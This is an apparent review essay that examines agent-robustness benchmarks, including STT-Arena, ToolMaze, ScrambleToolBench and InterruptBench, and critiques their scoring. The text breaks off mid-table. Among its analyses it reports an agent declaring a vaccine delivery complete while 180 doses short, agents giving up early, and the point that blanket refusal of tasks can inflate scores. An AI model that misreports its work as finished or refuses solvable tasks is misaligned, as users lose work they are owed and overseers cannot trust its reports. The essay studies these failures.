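Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by the equivalent of two tasks. Both models pass far fewer hard tasks than easy ones, but their low scores on the easy tasks are more surprising. Claude Opus 4.6 fails 58% of the easy tasks, even though each has an isolated, immediately visible conflict and needs at most one correction. The underlying jobs may be difficult even without the disruption, or some checklists may reject reasonable solutions.

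The models generally did well on window expiry, site mismatch and resource shift, and badly on priority reorder, route restriction, failure cascade and handoff failure. Hui and colleagues infer that models can handle a simple relocation of resources but not a chain of consequences across time and place. This is plausible, but each type of conflict has only 17 to 38 tasks, and some types may have scored lower only because they had more hard tasks.

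Hui and colleagues gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks. If every task had the same independent 30% chance of success on each attempt, about 94% would have been solved. Failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, which could be very hard or faulty. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues inspected the shop tasks that GPT-4 Turbo almost never solved. The conflicting times in the insulin example are a good reason to inspect the unsolved tasks here too.

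The published scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so they don't show how well current models replan. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between several computer-using agents, GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2%. These results suggest that conflicts in a shared environment are still difficult for these models, but they don't predict a score on STT-Arena, where a script causes the disruptions.

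### The same tasks without a trigger

To find out how much difficulty the changes add, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and restored the original checklists. All four models in this experiment scored lower with the triggers, and their ranking also changed substantially.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between two unrelated benchmarks, because the underlying jobs are the same. It shows that the disrupted tasks are harder, but it does not show that surprise is the reason. In the disrupted insulin task, the agent has to notice a change, but it also needs a faster vehicle and a new shipment, so the task would be harder even if the agent knew about the early closing from the start.

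A third version of each task could separate the two effects by starting with the changed records. For example, if a model passed 60% of the original tasks, 45% when the clinic closed early from the start, and 35% when the hours changed midway, the new circumstances would account for 15 of the 25 percentage points lost and the change during the run for the other 10.

Hui and colleagues suggest that models with high scores on ordinary tool-use benchmarks may have overfitted to fixed patterns. The change in ranking is consistent with this, but it could also occur because some models are better at the longer jobs that a disruption creates. With only four models, random variation could also swap two with similar scores.

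### Three patterns of failure

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring patterns. They give an example of each but don't count how often it occurred.

They call one pattern stale-state execution, in which an agent keeps acting on outdated information about its environment. In their example, the agent must ensure that irrigation of a field segment begins at 7 a.m. with valves V1, V2 and V3. It looks up the segment and finds that only V3 is assigned to it and that the valve is already open. It then requests an irrigation schedule under a guessed name and receives an error indicating that the schedule doesn't exist. More than 20 further guesses also fail. Finally, it assigns the two missing valves and closes V2 and V3 without looking up the state again.

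This case is poor evidence that agents act on stale reads, because nothing in the account changes except through the agent's own actions. The segment lookup was correct, and there is no sign that a schedule ever existed. The agent made a false assumption and kept it despite repeated errors, which could happen just as easily in a static environment. A trigger may have fired elsewhere in the run, but the published steps don't show one. Hui and colleagues also describe the case as repeated attempts to use a blocked route, although it involves neither a route nor a blockage.

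In the misdiagnosis example, an agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule requires the passenger to have a transit visa. The booking tool rejects the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent treats this as a formatting problem and tries the passenger's number in several other formats. It then confirms that the flight still has seats and tries to book again. It finally reroutes the trip through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. Hui and colleagues say it should have considered Istanbul or Doha.

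This agent had detected a problem, so prompting it to check the flight again would not have helped. It needed to work out what "ineligible" implied about other routes.

In the case illustrating missing verification, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic before 3 p.m. It reserves all 500 at one warehouse and sends a vehicle. The warehouse's cooling then fails, and the doses go into quarantine. The agent finds 320 doses at a second warehouse, sends them in another vehicle and declares the task complete, although it is still 180 doses short and a third warehouse has 200.

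The vaccine agent noticed the change and responded sensibly, but it didn't compare the result with the original request. The delivery and travel cases would get the same overall score, since both agents fail. A checklist can distinguish them if the benchmark also reports the result for each item. The vaccine agent passes the items for noticing the disruption and using another warehouse, and fails only those about the missing doses.

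### When the right answer is that it can't be done

In the 30 impossible tasks, the agent should recognize that no permitted solution exists and tell the user. For example, if every refrigerated vehicle in the insulin task were out of service until the afternoon, the agent should report this instead of sending an ordinary van. The user simulator insists on the original requirements, so negotiating a later delivery won't work. A language model reads the run and judges whether the agent recognized the problem and told the user.

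Most of the stronger models did better on these tasks than on those at any other level, and the top five in the table scored about 52% to 63%. Agents in World of Workflows identified none of the impossible tasks, perhaps because many effects there were hidden. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also tests principled refusal separately from planning.

The overall STT-Arena score combines refusal of impossible tasks with replanning on solvable ones. An agent that told every user the task was impossible would pass all 30 impossible tasks and no others, scoring 13.2% overall, slightly above GPT-5.4 mini. The 197 solvable tasks alone therefore give a better comparison of replanning. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 passes 32.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 passes 27.4%, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 on the full benchmark.

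The impossible tasks also complicate an experiment in which Hui and colleagues removed the user simulator. Every model they tested scored lower without it. The researchers conclude that models lack a robust understanding of what the user wants and become less confident when they have to replan without help.

Part of the fall may occur simply because the agent loses information when the simulated user is removed. That user often knows facts that help with the disruption, as when the coordinator knows about the faster vehicle. The benchmark's rules also allow an agent to write to the user only through a chat tool. Apart from tool calls, its only permitted output is a fixed phrase saying that the task is complete.

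If removing the user simulator also removes the chat tool, an agent has no permitted way to report that a task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 6.9 of its 35.4 points from such reports. To measure how much the user's guidance matters for replanning, researchers would need to compare scores on solvable tasks only, or leave the agent a way to send a final report.

### A small model trained on disruptions

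Hui and colleagues also trained STT-Agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, to handle these changes. They trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on 2,212 example runs and then used reinforcement learning, according to the model's online description, Miaow-Lab's *STT-Agent-RL*.

Before the example runs were used for training, a language model edited them to remove the three patterns of failure. It could delete, reorder or rewrite steps where an agent retried blindly instead of finding the cause of an error, failed to refresh its information after a change, or stopped without checking the final result.

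The next table shows what each stage added. The column for solvable tasks combines the published scores for the easy, medium and hard levels.

| Version | Solvable | Impossible | Overall | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.57% | 7.6 |
| Trained on unedited runs | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.10% | 32.7 |
| Trained on edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.11% | 15.3 |
| With reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.17% | – |

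Training raised the overall score by 16.6 points. About 7.2 of these come from the 30 impossible tasks, where the model succeeds by reporting that the task can't be done. Its success rate on these rose from 10% to 64%. The other 9.4 points come from the solvable tasks, where the success rate doubled, so the model also got better at completing disrupted tasks. Without knowing how often it wrongly reports that a solvable task can't be done, we can't tell how much of the gain on impossible tasks reflects better judgement and how much reflects a greater readiness to give up.

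Editing the example runs had a narrower benefit than Hui and colleagues suggest. It more than halved the number of calls, which makes the agent cheaper to run, but it barely changed the score on solvable tasks. Nearly all of the 2-point overall gain came from the impossible tasks. If the edits had taught the model to refresh its information and verify its results, the score on solvable tasks should have risen more.

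The STT-Arena abstract says that the trained model outperforms frontier models (the most capable available). In the full results, however, eight of the 20 other models score higher, including the five large closed ones and DeepSeek-V3.2. Hui and colleagues are more accurate in the project's repository, where they say that the trained model outperforms many open-source frontier models. It beats six of the nine large open models overall. On the solvable tasks alone, it also falls behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and is practically level with GLM-5.

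The training tasks came from the same process as the benchmark, with the same conflict types, levels and generating model, so the agent may have learned habits that suit these particular worlds, such as looking for a second vehicle or warehouse. Testing it on the versions without triggers would show whether it had become better at tool use in general, and testing it on another benchmark would show whether it can also adapt to changes in other environments.

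Yang and colleagues ran the second kind of test with DynaWeave. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 2,095 successful runs through changing scenarios and evaluated them on Gaia2, CostBench and the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*. Overall performance improved on all three benchmarks for every model size. The largest gain was on CostBench, where the 2-billion-parameter model went from completing 3.00% of tasks to 70.34%. A model that starts at 3% probably lacks basic skills for those tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the tools at all.

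## Changes to the tools and to the user's instructions

An agent's tools or goal can change while every record in its environment stays accurate. A tool may fail or return false data, an update may change a tool's name or behaviour, and the user may add to a request or withdraw part of it. In the benchmarks that test such changes, the data mostly stay the same until the agent acts, even where the designers call the environment dynamic.

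### One error message with four causes

Suppose an agent tries to book the €180 flight from Lisbon to Vienna, and the booking tool returns only the message "booking rejected". The table lists four possible causes.

| What happened | What the agent should do | Effect of repeating the call |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's server was briefly overloaded | Try again | Books the flight |
| An update renamed the tool's date argument | Reread the documentation | Fails again |
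| Another customer bought the last seat | Look for another flight | Fails again |
| The user now wants to fly on 15 May and declined the payment | Ask the user | Requests payment for the wrong flight again |

The agent can test most of these explanations without changing anything, though only the user can confirm that the plan has changed. It can reread the tool's description, look up the number of free seats and check its list of reservations. The last check is useful because a tool can return an error after a booking has gone through, and a second call would then buy a second seat. If the description is unchanged, seats are free and no reservation exists, a temporary fault becomes more likely and one more attempt is reasonable.

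An agent's recovery rate on a benchmark depends on how often each cause of failure occurs. An agent that always repeats a failed call would recover from 90% of failures if 90% of them were temporary, but from only 25% if the four causes were equally common.

### Tools that fail or return false data

ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, varies the routes through a task separately from the kind of fault. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 basic tasks, 100 for each of four structures:

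- a single chain of tools, none of which has a substitute
- a chain in which at least one step has a substitute, such as a second weather service
- a chain in which one sequence of tools can replace another
- a longer task with at least two such choices

The agent attempts each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. The four kinds differ in whether the tool returns an error or false output, and in whether the fault is temporary or permanent. "Service Temporarily Unavailable" is a temporary error, and "Tool Permanently Removed" is a permanent one. False output has the right format but the wrong content, such as a negative price, Tokyo's weather when the agent asked about Beijing, or a completed booking with no confirmation number. The designers required each falsehood to be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without looking anything up.

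A temporary fault affects only the first call, so repeating the call works. After a permanent fault, the agent has to take another route. A single chain has no other route, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

If several tools can do the same job, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent calls first. An agent therefore can't avoid it by chance, and every model receives the same prepared response. Gaia2's Noise tasks are less controlled because their tool failures occur at random.

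ToolMaze counts a run as recovered if the agent retries successfully, finds another route or rightly stops. It also measures the cost of recovery:

cost = 1 − (c\* / max(c, c\*)) × I(success)

Here c is the number of calls from the first faulty response to the end of the task, c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and I(success) is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses eight calls when four would have been enough has a cost of 0.5, and one that fails has a cost of 1.

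The designers ran each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned it about faults. The table gives success rates for three of the nine models.

| Model | Warning | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary false output | Permanent false output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
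| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 44.5% | 48.8% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

The tasks without faults used the ordinary prompt both times, so the differences in that column give an idea of chance variation. The largest difference among the nine models is 3.5 points.

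Models recovered much less often from false output than from error messages. With the warning, they recovered on average from 81% of temporary errors but only about 28% of temporary false outputs, although repeating the call would have fixed either. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for errors and about 18% for false outputs.

*When Tools Fail* concludes that better prompts don't solve the problem, which is true in that most models still did much worse with faults than without. But the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with temporary false output from 7% to 43%, so the model could often spot a false value when prompted to look for one. Its low score without the warning is mainly evidence that it accepted tool output too readily.

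The warning also includes an instruction to stop and report if no tool can complete a step. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention stopping and instructs the agent to complete every part of the task. In a single chain with a permanent error, stopping is the only correct outcome. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 1% of these runs with the ordinary prompt and 27% with the warning. Some failures under the ordinary prompt may therefore come from following an instruction that conflicts with the grading.

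The average recovery cost can be misleading too. Runs that never reach the fault count as zero, the same as a perfect recovery, so failing early can lower a model's average. When the false output was permanent and came without a warning, Qwen3.5-397B completed 2.3% of tasks and GLM-5.1 completed 8.5%, yet Qwen3.5-397B had the lower average recovery cost, 0.69 against 0.89. ToolMaze's combined score includes this measure. Without the warning, the two models' combined scores are almost equal, at 31.6 and 32.3, although their overall success rates are 21.7% and 37.0%.

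The designers also found that the success rate without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size, while the recovery rate rose by only 4.9. They infer that recovery is a separate skill that larger models don't acquire automatically. The comparison covers only six open models from several developers, so differences in training could explain much of the gap.

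*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines tool failures with a much larger choice of tools. The agent has more than 300, about half of them in seven simulated applications for messaging, shopping, flights and other services. A random seed determines both the starting records and the failures, so evaluators can repeat the same disruptions with another model. The tools also depend on one another. Before sending a message, the agent may have to speed up the network, find the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact. A run succeeds only if the agent makes every required change and no others.

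The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the 47 tasks. Three volunteers with experience of language-model agents averaged 93.6% with the same tools and documentation. GPT-5.1 completed 19.1%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to treat temporary failures as final. The conference summary of *ComplexMCP* lists giving up too early among the three main weaknesses of current agents.

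Judging by the call counts, this habit explains only part of GPT-5.1's score. The model averaged 0.33 failed or malformed calls per task, so at most a third of its runs contained such a call, but it failed 81% of its runs. If the count includes the injected failures, at least 48% of its runs failed without any error to recover from. GPT-5.1 made only 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, so it may often have stopped too early.

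Li and colleagues also found that agents often assumed a clean starting state. In their example, an agent adds an item to a shopping cart and checks out without noticing that the cart already contains a banana. This mistake can happen without a tool failure or an outside change. Evaluators could measure how much tool failures contribute to the low scores by running the same seeds with the failures switched off.

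### Tools that change between tasks

A company may split one booking tool into two, merge several into one or retire an old version. In ToolBench, such changes happened unplanned in live services. In *Δτ-Bench*, which is separate from the similarly named τ²-bench, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) program the changes. The tools change between tasks and stay fixed during each one.

The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 fields and six successive versions of the tools. Between versions, a program renames tools or their arguments, splits tools or combines them. The old tool may disappear or remain beside its replacement, and some descriptions may be incomplete or out of date. Automated checks confirm that every original function is still available in some form. For each task, the user's goal and the required changes to the records are the same in all six versions.

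Suppose that booking a flight takes three calls in version 1: one to hold a seat, one to add a passenger and one to pay. Version 2 adds a tool that does all three. An agent that keeps using the old tools still succeeds, so its success rate doesn't reveal that it missed the shorter route. Qiao and colleagues therefore calculate the shortest route available in each version and multiply each success by

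min(W\* / W, 1)

where W\* is the number of calls on the shortest route and W is the number the agent made. The agent with three calls would score 1/3 for this task. Two further measures apply the same score only to tasks whose best route has become shorter or longer since the previous version.

The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.5 without Codex. The Codex system's efficiency score, which counts failures as zero, was 26.9%.

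For a model that starts each task with no memory of earlier versions, each version is just another fixed set of tools, so these low scores aren't evidence that change itself makes the models perform worse. Adaptation matters only for an agent that keeps knowledge from earlier versions. Qiao and colleagues tested this with methods that write reusable instructions, called skills, from an agent's past runs. All four existing methods helped in version 1 but helped inconsistently in later versions. In version 3, agents using two of the methods scored zero on the tasks whose best route had become longer, while the agent without skills scored 11%.

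However, outdated skills don't seem to cause most of the failures. When Qiao and colleagues stopped updating a skill library after version 1, the success rate in later versions was 33.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 36.8% when they kept updating it. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 39.6% and 40.8%. Finding the right tools among many similar ones was a bigger problem. Success rose when the agent received only the relevant, current tools, and didn't rise further when the agent was also told the best order to use them in.

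The success measure is also lenient about side effects. A task counts as solved if the agent made the required changes, even if it made others too. An agent that books the right flight but also cancels another customer's reservation would pass, whereas it would fail in τ-bench.

### Tools that exchange their names

In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), the tools change after the agent has begun to learn them. The agent gets 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn\_x9", and no documentation, so it has to find out what each tool does by calling it. Each episode has five consecutive tasks, with a limit of 100 actions per task, and the agent keeps its history throughout. Between tasks, seven of the 28 names move to different tools, so a name that used to call a file-reading tool may now call one that lists network connections.

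During a task, the benchmark can also make 15% of valid calls time out, or require the agent to finish a sequence within ten actions of starting it.

Across 15 models, the average share of completed episodes fell from 93% in the ordinary version to 3% with all the difficulties combined. Hiding the names and documentation alone lowered the average to 32%, so most of the fall was not due to change. If a model can't learn the tools, its results don't show whether it would adapt when the tools change. Three models completed every episode with stable hidden names, so their results are more informative about adaptation.

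| Model | Stable names | Names move | Timeouts | Ten-action limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 25% |

Each figure covers 20 episodes, so one episode accounts for five percentage points. These models did well when only the names moved, but they needed more calls. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 116 actions per successful episode with stable names and 194 when they moved. This increase probably helps explain the sharp drop in the last column, because an agent that has to search for a moved tool can easily exceed a limit of ten actions.

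Toh and colleagues point out that a much cheaper search was possible. The seven names always move in a cycle. Suppose the agent calls A, which used to read files, and gets a network result instead. Its notes from earlier tasks show that the network tool used to be called B. The network tool has moved from B to A, so B must now belong to some other tool, and the agent should call B next. If it keeps following the chain in this way, it finds the file reader after at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, so with complete and current notes the expected extra cost is

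(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls

The expression in brackets is the chance, about 71%, that at least one of the four tools has moved.

The models rarely followed the chain. After discovering a changed name, Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 14.1% and 10.6%. More reasoning made Claude's search less wasteful but didn't make it follow the chain more often.

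Toh and colleagues calculate that, from the second task on, Gemini took 5.6 times as many extra actions to recover as the ideal method, and Claude took 7.5 times as many. These ratios count every action beyond the five needed to solve a task, including some extra actions that the models also took when the names were stable. Subtracting the extra actions in the stable-name runs leaves about 19 per task for Gemini and 21 for Claude, between four and five times as many as the ideal method.

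The models also hadn't met the conditions for the ideal method, because by the end of the first task they had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools on average, which left gaps in their notes. Real software updates seldom rotate names among tools. The experiment is good evidence that these models search inefficiently for a hidden pattern, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a renamed booking tool with new documentation.

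In one failed run, Qwen3.6-27B had learned which tool searched for files. After the tool names were reassigned, the same call returned empty results. The model guessed that the file had a different name and kept calling the tool with new search patterns, without considering that the tool itself had changed.

Giving four models a written memory of the tools raised their average completion rate by 14 points when names moved. But the memory can also preserve a model's outdated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more episodes with it but called outdated names slightly more often, 2.8 times per task instead of 2.4.

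### Users who change the request

A user may correct a mistake or have a new idea while the agent is working. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, test how agents handle such changes with InterruptBench. They start from the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which take place on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. A language model splits each original request into an incomplete or incorrect first request and a later message that completes or corrects it. The final goal is the same as in the original task, so the original grader still works.

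The later message can change the request by addition, revision or retraction. When booking a flight, for example, the user might add a missing requirement ("it has to be direct"), correct an error ("I meant 15 May, not 14 May") or drop a requirement ("it doesn't have to be direct after all").

To time the interruption, Zou and colleagues first let the agent work on the initial request uninterrupted and count its actions. They then replay the run and insert the message after 60% of those actions, so if the first run took ten actions, the message comes after the sixth. This puts the interruption at a similar stage for every model, but a model that takes a roundabout route gets the message after more actions. The time a model spends generating text doesn't affect when the message arrives.

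For additions, the published counts can be used to compare runs where the agent received the message with runs where it never did. The table shows the share of tasks where the agent achieved the final goal.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
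| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Every model used the new information. Zou and colleagues required each message to be necessary for the correct answer, so the first column should contain only zeros. But Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22 of the 165 tasks without the message, so some successes in the second column may not depend on it either.

In the revision tasks, most models almost never succeeded without the correction. With it, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate passed 50% within about 15 further actions. Retractions made the least difference, because agents that never received the message often succeeded anyway. For example, an agent that keeps looking for a direct flight may still find one that suits a user who no longer insists on it. Retractions mainly helped agents finish sooner.

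For all three kinds, most successes came within about ten actions of the message. Additions hardly changed the total number of actions, but they often made the models write more. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated about 1,700 extra tokens per task, compared with 140 for Claude Opus 4.5.

A run without the message gives a useful lower limit, but it can't show how much harm the interruption does. As with STT-Arena's triggers, measuring that harm would require a comparison with an agent that has all the information from the start.

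InterruptBench also leaves out changes that would invalidate the agent's earlier progress, according to Zou and colleagues' description of its messages. Such changes are harder to handle. If a user moves a trip to 15 May after the agent has paid for a flight on 14 May, the agent has to find out whether it can cancel, tell the user what that would cost and perhaps get permission before it books again.

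### Which tests require a diagnosis

An agent can pass many of these tests without diagnosing the problem if it repeats a failed call once, then tries another tool, and stops and reports if that fails too. In ToolMaze, this rule handles both temporary and permanent errors. It wastes a call when the error message indicates that the tool is permanently unavailable, but this affects only the recovery cost, not the success rate or the recovery rate. If four calls would have been enough, one wasted call raises the recovery cost from 0 to 0.2. False output is a better test, because the agent has to notice the problem before any rule can help.

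ComplexMCP grades the final records, so it accepts any recovery that leaves no unwanted changes. Δτ-Bench grades in much the same way, but its efficiency score penalizes detours. In InterruptBench, the agent doesn't have to diagnose the cause, because the user's message states what has changed.

ScrambleToolBench comes closest to testing the diagnosis itself. When a test combines timeouts with names that move between tools, an agent should repeat a call that timed out and stop using a name that now belongs to another tool. Toh and colleagues count how often it does each. When only timeouts occurred, Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the calls that timed out, and GPT-OSS 20B repeated none.

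They report that most models became less persistent once the names also changed, which would suggest that the models confused the two causes. The evidence is mixed, because the share of timed-out calls that a model eventually repeated fell in eight of the 15 models and rose in seven. A low rate of repetition also doesn't always lead to failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately repeated only 13% of its timed-out calls but completed 85% of those episodes.

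In ScrambleToolBench, a timeout returns a message that identifies it, while calling a name that now belongs to another tool returns that tool's output or a request for different arguments. Real errors can be more ambiguous. In STT-Arena, for example, an agent blamed a rejected booking on formatting when the passenger needed a visa.

A stricter test could include an equal number of cases for each of the four causes of "booking rejected", with the same error message every time. The grader would check the agent's first action after the error that could change a record or contact the user. An agent that always responded the same way would pass a quarter of the cases. The grader would have to allow lookups before that action without penalty, since a careful agent uses them to identify the cause.

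## What a score supports about an agent's robustness

Suppose a company tests an agent on booking tasks in which fares rise, seats sell out and tools fail, and the agent completes 70% of them. The company would like to conclude that the agent will cope with such changes when real customers use it. That conclusion needs four premises:

- When the agent fails, the change is the cause.
- The results separate failures to detect a change, to diagnose it, to replan and to act in time.
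- The benchmark's changes resemble those in real use, both in kind and in frequency.
- The differences between scores are larger than the noise.

### Runs with and without the change

An agent that fails 30% of the disrupted bookings might fail 30% of ordinary bookings too. To measure the effect of the change, evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks with the same grader, once with the change and once without it, and take the difference between the two success rates. Hui and colleagues made this comparison when they removed the triggers from STT-Arena.

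Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built such pairs for agents that use the command line. A language model examines successful runs and finds an assumption that the instruction doesn't mention, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder. It then alters the environment to make the assumption false, leaving the instruction and grader unchanged. Singh and colleagues keep a pair only if the original solution fails in the altered environment and an adapted solution succeeds.

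The table shows success rates for five of the seven models on 140 pairs, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Original task | Altered task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |

The average gap across the seven models was 30.7 points on this set of tasks, and 26.0 and 16.5 points on two others. GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than Kimi 2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the altered ones, so someone who relies on ordinary scores can choose the wrong model for a changed environment. GPT-5.5 has an advantage in this comparison because Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved at least once.

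The folder is already read-only when the run begins, so these environments are static. The experiment tests how agents respond when an environment differs from what they expect, but not whether they notice that an earlier observation has become outdated.

The altered task may also be harder even for an agent that knows about the alteration. Singh and colleagues checked this by stating the alteration in the instruction, without advising the agent how to handle it. This recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Most of the gap therefore came from having to discover the alteration, and the rest from the extra difficulty of the altered task.

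A small gap doesn't always mean that an agent is robust. *AdaExploreBench*, by Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), has agents choose among four actions in a series of cases, such as possible security incidents. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can test invented cases to learn the rule. The rule changes midway without notice. A random agent scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 100.

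Removing the rule change raised the models' average score by 6.2 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 14.7. It hardly raised the scores of the weakest models or of GPT-6 Sol, which scored 61.9 with the change. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-6 Sol already performed almost as well with the change as it could under a fixed rule, while the weakest models had not learned the original rule, so changing it could do little to lower their scores.

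The gap between an agent's success rates on original and altered tasks can also grow while the agent improves on both. When Singh and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B ordinary training on terminal tasks, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Evaluators should therefore publish both success rates, not just the difference.

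### Faults in the benchmark

A paired comparison still gives the wrong answer if the benchmark doesn't work as intended. For example, the change may happen before the agent has seen the old value, or the grader may apply the wrong rule. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for such faults. Before any model runs, scripted agents confirm that the change happens once and at the right time, that a correct solution still exists, and that the grader can tell right outcomes from wrong ones. After each run, separate code recomputes the verdict from the logs.

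Checks of this kind would probably have exposed the conflicting deadlines in STT-Arena's insulin example, but they don't catch everything. Kadu and colleagues' system caught 25 of 39 deliberately corrupted records from an outside generator, compared with 4 for simple log checks.

### A grid game with every disturbance switched on

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a small grid world where they must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself. It can move, interact with the square in front of it, or use energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. Some squares follow rules the agent isn't told and may turn into a key, a hazard or nothing.

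The main experiment combines several disturbances: observations contain errors, moves sometimes fail and hazards spread. Every 25 steps the "weather" can change how reliable actions are, every 50 steps the agent may jump to another square, and every 100 steps its abilities change. All of this depends on the number of steps taken, so reasoning for longer between steps carries no penalty. The table gives the share of 50 games won at each grid size.

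| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that there is a large gap between solving tasks and being robust under realistic conditions. But every game in the main experiment has disturbances, so the table can't show how large the gap is. For example, GPT-5.2 might win 30% or 90% of 10 × 10 games without disturbances.

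The wins also give little evidence about some of the disturbances. Among the four stronger models, winning games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, depending on the model and grid, so most wins must have come before step 100, when the agent's abilities first change. GPT-5 mini's average win on the smallest grid came before even the first change of weather.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested four disturbances one at a time. This is the right kind of comparison, but each setting had only five games. Some disturbances seemed to help. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps, and moderate observation errors appeared to improve two models. They suggest that disruption can help an agent explore, which is possible because a jump may take the agent to a useful part of the grid. But if a model had a 50% chance of winning in each of two settings, its win rates over five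 games each would still differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

### Where the response breaks down

An agent that misses a change needs different help from one that notices it and makes a bad new plan. Kadu and colleagues separated these problems by varying what the agent saw just before it acted. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and a session's location changes in the clinic's records without an announcement after the agent has seen it. In the other, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read the policy. The correct amount to approve is the smaller of the new limit and the claim minus the deductible.

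The change happens in every run in the table.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Claude Opus 5 could complete the clinic booking once it had the new location, so its failures came from not finding that location. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed half of the insurance claims when it had the current policy, so failing to detect the change was only part of its problem.

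Opus 5 rechecked the insurance policy unprompted. The wording of the request may be the reason, since the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions have no such phrase. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would have made the model look either careless or careful, depending on the task. Kadu and colleagues also point out that their comparison measures the effect of the extra information, not the effect of the change, because the change happens under every condition.

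*FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) separates the stages in another way. It has a model plan an escape from a burning room on a grid. The model sees the first six rounds, in which the fire spreads and obstacles may move, and then writes its whole route in advance. In each of the 500 scenarios, a route exists whether or not the room changes further, but the changes alter the length of the shortest route. In one example, the fire lengthens it from 8 steps to 10.

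Zhu and colleagues test the whole task and also test each stage separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier stages. The table shows scores out of 100 for the only two models that did well in the static version.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task, static version | 74.8 | 80.8 |
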